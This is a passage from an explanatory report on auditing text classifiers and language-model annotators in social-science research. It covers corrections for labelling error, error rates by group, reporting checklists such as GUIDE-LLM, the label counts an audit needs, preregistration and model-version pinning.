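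With 1,000 labels, human labels alone missed fewer effects than the corrections at any given rate of false positives, so the trade-off does not explain why they did better. In theory, a correction with the best weight should do at least as well as human labels, but this holds only in large samples, and the corrections have to estimate extra quantities from the same labels. Many of the datasets were also small, and the researchers allowed the human labels to cover up to 70% of a dataset, which leaves little for a model to add. Egami and colleagues and Gligorić and colleagues found gains over human labels alone, but they measured precision instead of counting significant results, and a modest gain in precision changes the significance of few results. Together, the results support collecting human labels first and expecting a moderate benefit from the tool.

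### What a correction cannot repair

All of these methods need a labeled subset that represents the collection. In the pager study, a correction based on early-morning messages would have left the automatic alerts in the evening's anger score. Labels from an older dataset or another website have the same problem. Gaps in the sample are also a problem, because if readers skip the comments they find confusing, the researcher no longer knows each comment's chance of being labeled. One of Baumann and colleagues' sampling plans selected only the texts the model was least confident about. The model's confident mistakes then had no chance of being labeled, so the guarantee behind design-based supervised learning no longer applied.

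The corrections also treat human labels as the truth. Suppose 10% of comments are uncivil, but careless readers miss a fifth of them and wrongly flag 5% of the civil ones. They would label 12.5% of all comments uncivil, and even a perfectly executed correction would centre its interval on that figure rather than 10%. If the readers judge one party's politicians more harshly, as the Polish students may have done, the corrected estimate will have the same bias. TeBlunthuis and colleagues note that their method could be extended to allow for human error, but this would require further assumptions because nobody observes the true label.

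A vague construct stays vague after correction, because the correction only moves the tool's estimate towards whatever definition the human labels follow. Fang and colleagues warn that language models reproduce such ambiguity and sometimes amplify it. Camuffo and colleagues advise against using the models for constructs with contested validity, where disagreement between experts is meaningful. That advice may be too strict for a study of incivility if the researcher states the definition and reports how much the human labellers disagreed. A narrow interval around the corrected share would still reflect only sampling uncertainty, not disagreement over what incivility is.

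## Auditing a text tool and reporting what was found

Readers of a published study can judge its text tool only from what the researchers report about it. Most of the 48 classifier studies that TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed reported measures such as precision or recall. But only 19% mentioned that the classifier's mistakes might introduce measurement error, and only one study corrected for them. Many still used the classifier's labels in analyses with several variables, as a predictor in 44% of the studies and as the outcome in 40%.

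Advice on language models has a similar gap. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that tested LLM annotators or gave guidance on using them. Eighty-five recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, and 48 of those disregarded validation. Only four papers mentioned that labelling errors could lead to false conclusions in later analyses.

Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, reviewed 2,143 papers from eight leading social science journals and found 27 that used a language model to measure a concept, in 50 separate tasks. The papers reported no validation for eight tasks and only one kind of evidence for 28 of the other 42. Across all the tasks, the most common kind was agreement with a reference such as human labels. In 29 tasks, the researchers using the model identified the concept with only a word or short phrase, such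 as "offensive".

The reference was sometimes weak. In eight tasks it came from a ready-made tool such as LIWC, and for six of these the researchers had not checked that tool on their own texts. One study compared the model with human labels for 50 of its 68,000 posts, a sample that would be too small even if the full set were much smaller. If a tenth of the posts have the property, the sample contains about five of them, and a tool that detects four of the five could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 28% to over 99%.

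Readers also need to know how the human labels were produced. According to *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), papers on language technology often report how they recruited annotators and how many labels they collected, but they often omit how the annotators were trained and how closely they agreed. Reporting improved between 2018 and 2025 but remains uneven.

### Four proposals for better evidence

Model cards, such as those Jigsaw published for Perspective, describe a tool in general. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in 2019. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, describe whose language a dataset contains and who labelled it. Both help a researcher choose a tool, but they can't show how often it errs on the researcher's own texts.

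In ValiTex, Birkenmaier and colleagues ask researchers for three types of evidence. Substantive evidence is the argument for the measure, including a definition of the construct and how it should appear in text. Structural evidence comes from examining the tool and its output, for example reading the texts with the highest scores. External evidence compares the scores with independent information, above all human labels. The ValiTex checklist marks each step as recommended or optional for seven uses of text tools, and researchers who skip a recommended step should explain why.

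For six of the seven uses, the checklist recommends comparing the tool's performance across known subgroups. However, it relies on the researcher's "subjective assessment" of the results and does not specify how many labels to collect. A researcher could compare 20 texts per group, see no obvious problem and proceed with the study.

Li and colleagues designed their validity card for embedding measures. It has five parts:

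- stability, meaning that small, defensible changes to the method barely change the scores
- agreement with an independent measure of the construct
- evidence that the score is more than a stand-in for topic, style or similar factors
- a known-groups check, which is optional
- prediction of outcomes that the construct should affect.

Their measure of gratitude in Reddit comments was reasonably stable, with an agreement of 0.85 between eight variants, where 1 is perfect. For the third part, they tested how well topic and style alone could distinguish grateful comments from others. Topic and style scored 0.966 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and adding the gratitude score raised this to 0.983. The gratitude score therefore added some information, but there was little room for improvement. Li and colleagues coded 17 influential papers that proposed such measures and found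 that none had fully shown its score to be distinct from factors like topic and style. The card would help expose a score that mostly measures topic, but it does not include error rates for each group.

The ten requirements from Hartmann and colleagues are for people who build and run a shared tool. Five are technical: versions that researchers can cite, a stated construct with limits, access to the context of a comment, scores that reflect how much people agree, and separate validation in every language. The other five concern governance: independence from vendors, openness, a definition developed with affected communities, continuing audits, and funding from several sources.

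Hartmann and colleagues found no existing toxicity classifier that meets both the version and the construct requirements. Detoxify inherited Jigsaw's construct, and OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name. A shared tool is possible in principle. Dynabench, a platform for testing language technology, began at Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. But Hartmann and colleagues did not estimate what a replacement for Perspective would cost, so the requirements are of little immediate use to a researcher with texts to score.

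*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) presents the fourth proposal, GUIDE-LLM. It covers any study in which a language model is an integral part of the research.

| | Who uses it | Human labels | Errors by group | Tool version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValiTex | Researchers with any text tool | Recommended | Recommended for six of seven uses | Report it; avoid closed services |
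| Validity card | Researchers with embedding measures | When feasible | Not specified | Not specified |
| GUIDE-LLM | Researchers with language models | Report whether people checked the output | Optional | Core item |
| Ten requirements | Builders of shared tools | Publish the labelling scheme and data | Report results for every language | Required |

### How GUIDE-LLM got its 14 items

Feuerriegel and colleagues used a Delphi process, in which experts judge proposals separately over several rounds and the organisers revise the proposals between rounds. A core team drafted 29 items, and 68 experts rated each from −2 (strongly exclude) to +2 (strongly include). The team dropped one item and merged others, leaving 22. A panel of 80 experts then voted on each item, which needed more than two-thirds of the votes to be included. Fourteen passed, and the other eight became optional. The table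 shows some of the results.

| Item | Votes to include | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and exact version | 100% | Core |
| Exact prompts | 98.8% | Core |
| Human validation of outputs | 85.0% | Core |
| Funding and competing interests | 72.5% | Core |
| Conversation transcripts | 66.2% | Optional |
| Possible bias or other systematic differences | 60.0% | Optional |
| Comparison with other models or methods | 48.8% | Optional |
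| Reasons for the prompt design | 36.2% | Optional |

The bias item got 48 of the 54 votes it needed. In the *GUIDE-LLM* template, it covers whether a model might perform differently "across groups, languages, or contexts" in ways that could affect the conclusions. Researchers can use it to describe any checks, such as subgroup analyses.

The human validation item does not fill this gap. Its notes cover who checked the outputs, how those outputs were chosen and how far the checkers agreed, but not separate results by group. Researchers may also answer "No" or "N/A", because Feuerriegel and colleagues deliberately set no required method or threshold. A study could report that its tool was 92% accurate on a random sample and complete the item properly. Perspective had that accuracy on the news comments, but its errors still produced a false relationship between likes and toxicity.

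### The bias item: optional or compulsory

Feuerriegel and colleagues kept the list short because long checklists are burdensome and can encourage people to tick boxes without thinking. *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025) describes longer alternatives, such as TRIPOD-LLM for healthcare, which has 19 main items and 50 sub-items and covers fairness. The experts also wanted items that apply to most studies. Several said informally that they had voted against items they considered valuable because these mattered only in some contexts. For example, a study that uses a language model only to draft survey questions has no labelling errors to compare between groups.

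A short list also makes sense because researchers often omit the basics. If a study names only "ChatGPT" and gives no prompt, readers have nothing to check. Including the basics in every paper would be an improvement.

But in a study that compares groups, the optional item matters more to whether the finding is true than most of the core items do. Knowing the exact version and prompt helps another researcher repeat the labelling, including its errors, but not find out whether those errors favour one group. The item's irrelevance to some studies is also a weak reason to leave it out of the core list, since researchers can write "N/A" and the list already includes an item on personal data that many studies will not need.

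The item's original wording may partly explain the vote. In the first round, the item concerned bias, stereotypes and discrimination in a model's output, and it received one of the lowest average ratings, 0.3. The team broadened the wording before the second round, but some experts may still have seen the item as a question of ethics rather than measurement. The panel was also an imperfect guide to the field's views. The experts became co-authors of the checklist, they could not abstain in the second round, and 68 of the 80 worked in North America or Europe.

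A better rule would require any study that uses a model's labels to compare groups, periods or languages to report error rates for each of them. Other studies could write "N/A". The item should also require figures, because a researcher can now tick "No" to the question about potential bias without having checked for it.

### An audit built around the study's comparison

The audit tests whether the tool's errors could have produced the main finding, so the researcher first writes down the comparison the finding depends on, such as the gap between two parties. The labels must cover that comparison, so a study of a trend needs labels from each period, and a study of age needs them from across the age range.

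Next, the researcher draws a random sample of texts from each group, because a single random sample from the whole collection would contain too few texts from a small group. People then label the texts without knowing which group each came from. This usually means hiding names and party labels, which can influence readers as well as models.

Suppose a tool flags 17.0% of Party A's comments as uncivil and 21.5% of Party B's, and people read 760 comments from each party.

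| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncivil according to the tool, all comments | 17.0% | 21.5% |
| False positive rate, with 95% margin | 10% ± 2 | 15% ± 3 |
| Sensitivity, with 95% margin | 80% ± 9 | 80% ± 9 |
| Uncivil according to readers | 10% | 10% |

The difference in false positive rates accounts for the whole gap. If the researcher re-estimates the result with a weighted correction based on these labels, the gap becomes zero, give or take about 2.6 points. The paper should report that corrected result as its main finding, alongside the table.

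Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, describe an audit of the codebook, the written rules for labelling. Reviewers examine individual errors and decide whether each came from the model, an unclear rule or an inconsistent human label. In two published codebooks, Tai and Li found incomplete or contradictory rules, and revising them reduced the errors on texts set aside for testing. Some revisions helped both models they tested, but others helped only one.

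The researcher should also repeat the analysis with other tools or prompts, because their errors can differ greatly. Kotte found that Zephyr missed 73% of offensive tweets, Mistral 31% and Qwen2.5 26%. A finding that holds across such different tools is more credible, although tools can share a mistake. Name substitution is another easy check. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), for example, puts seven groups into the same sentences to find out which groups a hate speech classifier gets wrong more often.

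### How many labels an audit needs

To detect a difference between false positive rates $f_A$ and $f_B$, the number of truly civil texts needed in each group is approximately

$$n=\frac{7.85\,\left[f_A(1-f_A)+f_B(1-f_B)\right]}{(f_A-f_B)^2}$$

The 7.85 comes from the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 10% and 15%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680. The same formula works for sensitivity when applied to truly uncivil texts.

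The table applies it to two groups in which 10% of comments are uncivil. The last column shows how large a false gap each difference in error rates would create. The figures are rounded.

| Error rates in the two groups | Texts needed per group | Comments to read per group | False gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rates of 5% and 15% | 140 civil | 150 | 9 points |
| False positive rates of 10% and 15% | 680 civil | 760 | 4.5 points |
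| False positive rates of 10% and 12% | 3,800 civil | 4,300 | 1.8 points |
| Sensitivities of 80% and 60% | 79 uncivil | 790 | 2 points |
| Sensitivities of 80% and 70% | 290 uncivil | 2,900 | 1 point |

Differences in sensitivity are expensive to detect when the construct is rare, but they also distort the result less, because they affect only the uncivil tenth of the comments. A five-point difference in false positive rates distorts the result more than a 20-point difference in sensitivity. For a rare construct, a researcher with a limited budget should therefore concentrate on false positives. Sensitivity matters more when the construct is present in most texts.

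Sampling flagged and unflagged comments separately, as for a corrected estimate, can considerably reduce the number that must be read. In the example with rates of 10% and 15%, reading 55 flagged and 55 unflagged comments per group would give about the same power as reading 760 random comments. But 55 unflagged comments would include only about one that the tool had missed, so this smaller audit would provide almost no information about sensitivity.

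Finding no significant difference in an audit does not show that the error rates are equal. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports 21 tests of whether a language model disagreed more often with human annotators from some demographic groups than from others. None was significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. But in one dataset the model disagreed with 38% of the labels from Black annotators and with 23% to 30% of those from other ethnic groups. That gap may be due to chance, but a researcher studying how Black readers judge texts could not safely ignore it.

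The interval is therefore more useful than the test. If the tool wrongly flagged exactly 10% of 680 civil comments in each group, the margin of error around the difference would still be about 3 points. False positives alone could then explain a reported gap of 2 points, but not one of 10.

### Registering the tool and the prompt in advance

A careful audit of one tool is less convincing if the researcher tried twenty and chose the one that gave the desired result. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers preregister their choice of model and prompt, by publishing a dated record of it before running the analysis, and report every combination they tested. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) includes a template for doing this.

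A useful registration would name the exact model version, the full prompt, any threshold, the rule for turning replies into labels, and the alternative tools for the repeat analysis. Before registering, the researcher can still improve the prompt by testing it against human labels for a pilot sample. Hiding each author's group during this stage prevents the researcher from favouring a prompt because it produces the expected difference between groups.

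Preregistration works less well for labelling studies than for experiments, because the texts usually exist before the registration, while an experiment's data do not. A researcher could run several models on the texts in an afternoon and then register the one that gave the desired result. Registration also doesn't correct a tool's systematic error. If a model makes more false alarms for one party, it will produce the same false finding whether or not it was registered.

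### Fixing the version and saving the labels

In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) show that papers rarely identify their models precisely. They extracted the models used in 74,029 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2026. Only 14% of the mentions of closed commercial models included an exact version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" rather than "GPT-4o". By June 2026, 71.6% of the papers that used such models relied on at least one that its provider had since deprecated (marked for retirement), and about a third used one that had already been shut down. In 1,348 papers, all the closed models used from the three main providers were no longer available.

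Many of these papers are about the models themselves, so the figures may not apply to social science. Still, Dong and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tried to reproduce 85 papers that relied on OpenAI models and could not fully reproduce any of them. Dong and colleagues propose that every paper state the model's exact version, how the researchers accessed it, whether it is still available, what others can do once it is not, and what it cost.

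Birkenmaier and colleagues go further and advise against measuring constructs with closed services at all, since a provider can change the model without notice, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. Researchers can avoid that risk by storing a copy of a downloadable model. But if a closed model makes far fewer errors, or errors that differ less between groups, refusing to use it would make the finding easier to repeat but less accurate.

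Saving the labels with the texts, or with identifiers that lead to them, solves much of this problem because others can still measure a closed tool's errors in each group. Hartmann and colleagues also recommend archiving the request date, the threshold and the version.

The archive should include the model's full replies and any texts it did not label. Desai and colleagues found that only four of the 27 papers explained how they extracted labels from the model's replies. One study discarded the posts that triggered a provider's content filter. Suppose 10% of each party's comments are uncivil, and a filter blocks a quarter of the uncivil comments from one party and none from the other. The measured shares of uncivil comments would then be 7.7% and 10%, even if the model labelled every remaining comment correctly.

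### Whether checklists change what researchers do

Researchers have already begun to use GUIDE-LLM. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports on the core items and warns that the provider's model names may later refer to different versions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) also covers the optional items. But two early examples are too few to show whether the checklist will improve ordinary practice. The best evidence on that comes from medicine and biology.

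*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* tested ARRIVE, a checklist for reporting animal experiments. In 2015, the journal PLOS ONE randomly divided 1,689 submitted manuscripts into two groups and asked the authors in one group to complete the checklist. Trained reviewers then compared the manuscripts with a detailed, 108-item version of the guidelines. No manuscript in either group complied fully. Full compliance was an extremely demanding standard, but only one individual item improved. The share of manuscripts that gave details of how the animals were kept rose from 52.1% to 74.1%.

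Studies without random assignment have found mixed results on whether guidelines improve reporting. According to the *TRIPOD statement*, reporting improved modestly after the publication of guidelines for randomised trials (CONSORT) and diagnostic tests (STARD), but there was no clear improvement after those for observational studies or tumour markers. Journals that endorsed CONSORT or STARD published more complete reports than journals that did not. This difference may exaggerate the effect of endorsement, because careful journals are probably more likely to endorse a guideline. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* mentions a review of nine guidelines that reached no firm conclusion about endorsement. Reporting remains incomplete even for CONSORT, according to *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is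 actually reported in published papers*.

GUIDE-LLM could do better than ARRIVE because it has only 14 core items, and authors can complete several of them by copying a prompt or a version name. Error rates for each group are harder to supply because someone has to read the texts, so journals would probably have to require them. An editor could check quickly by looking for a table with the two error rates, their margins and the number of labels for each group. Many researchers could produce a rough version from labels they already have, since anyone who reports precision or recall must have some human labels. Dividing those by group takes a few lines of code, although the margins may be too wide for firm conclusions.
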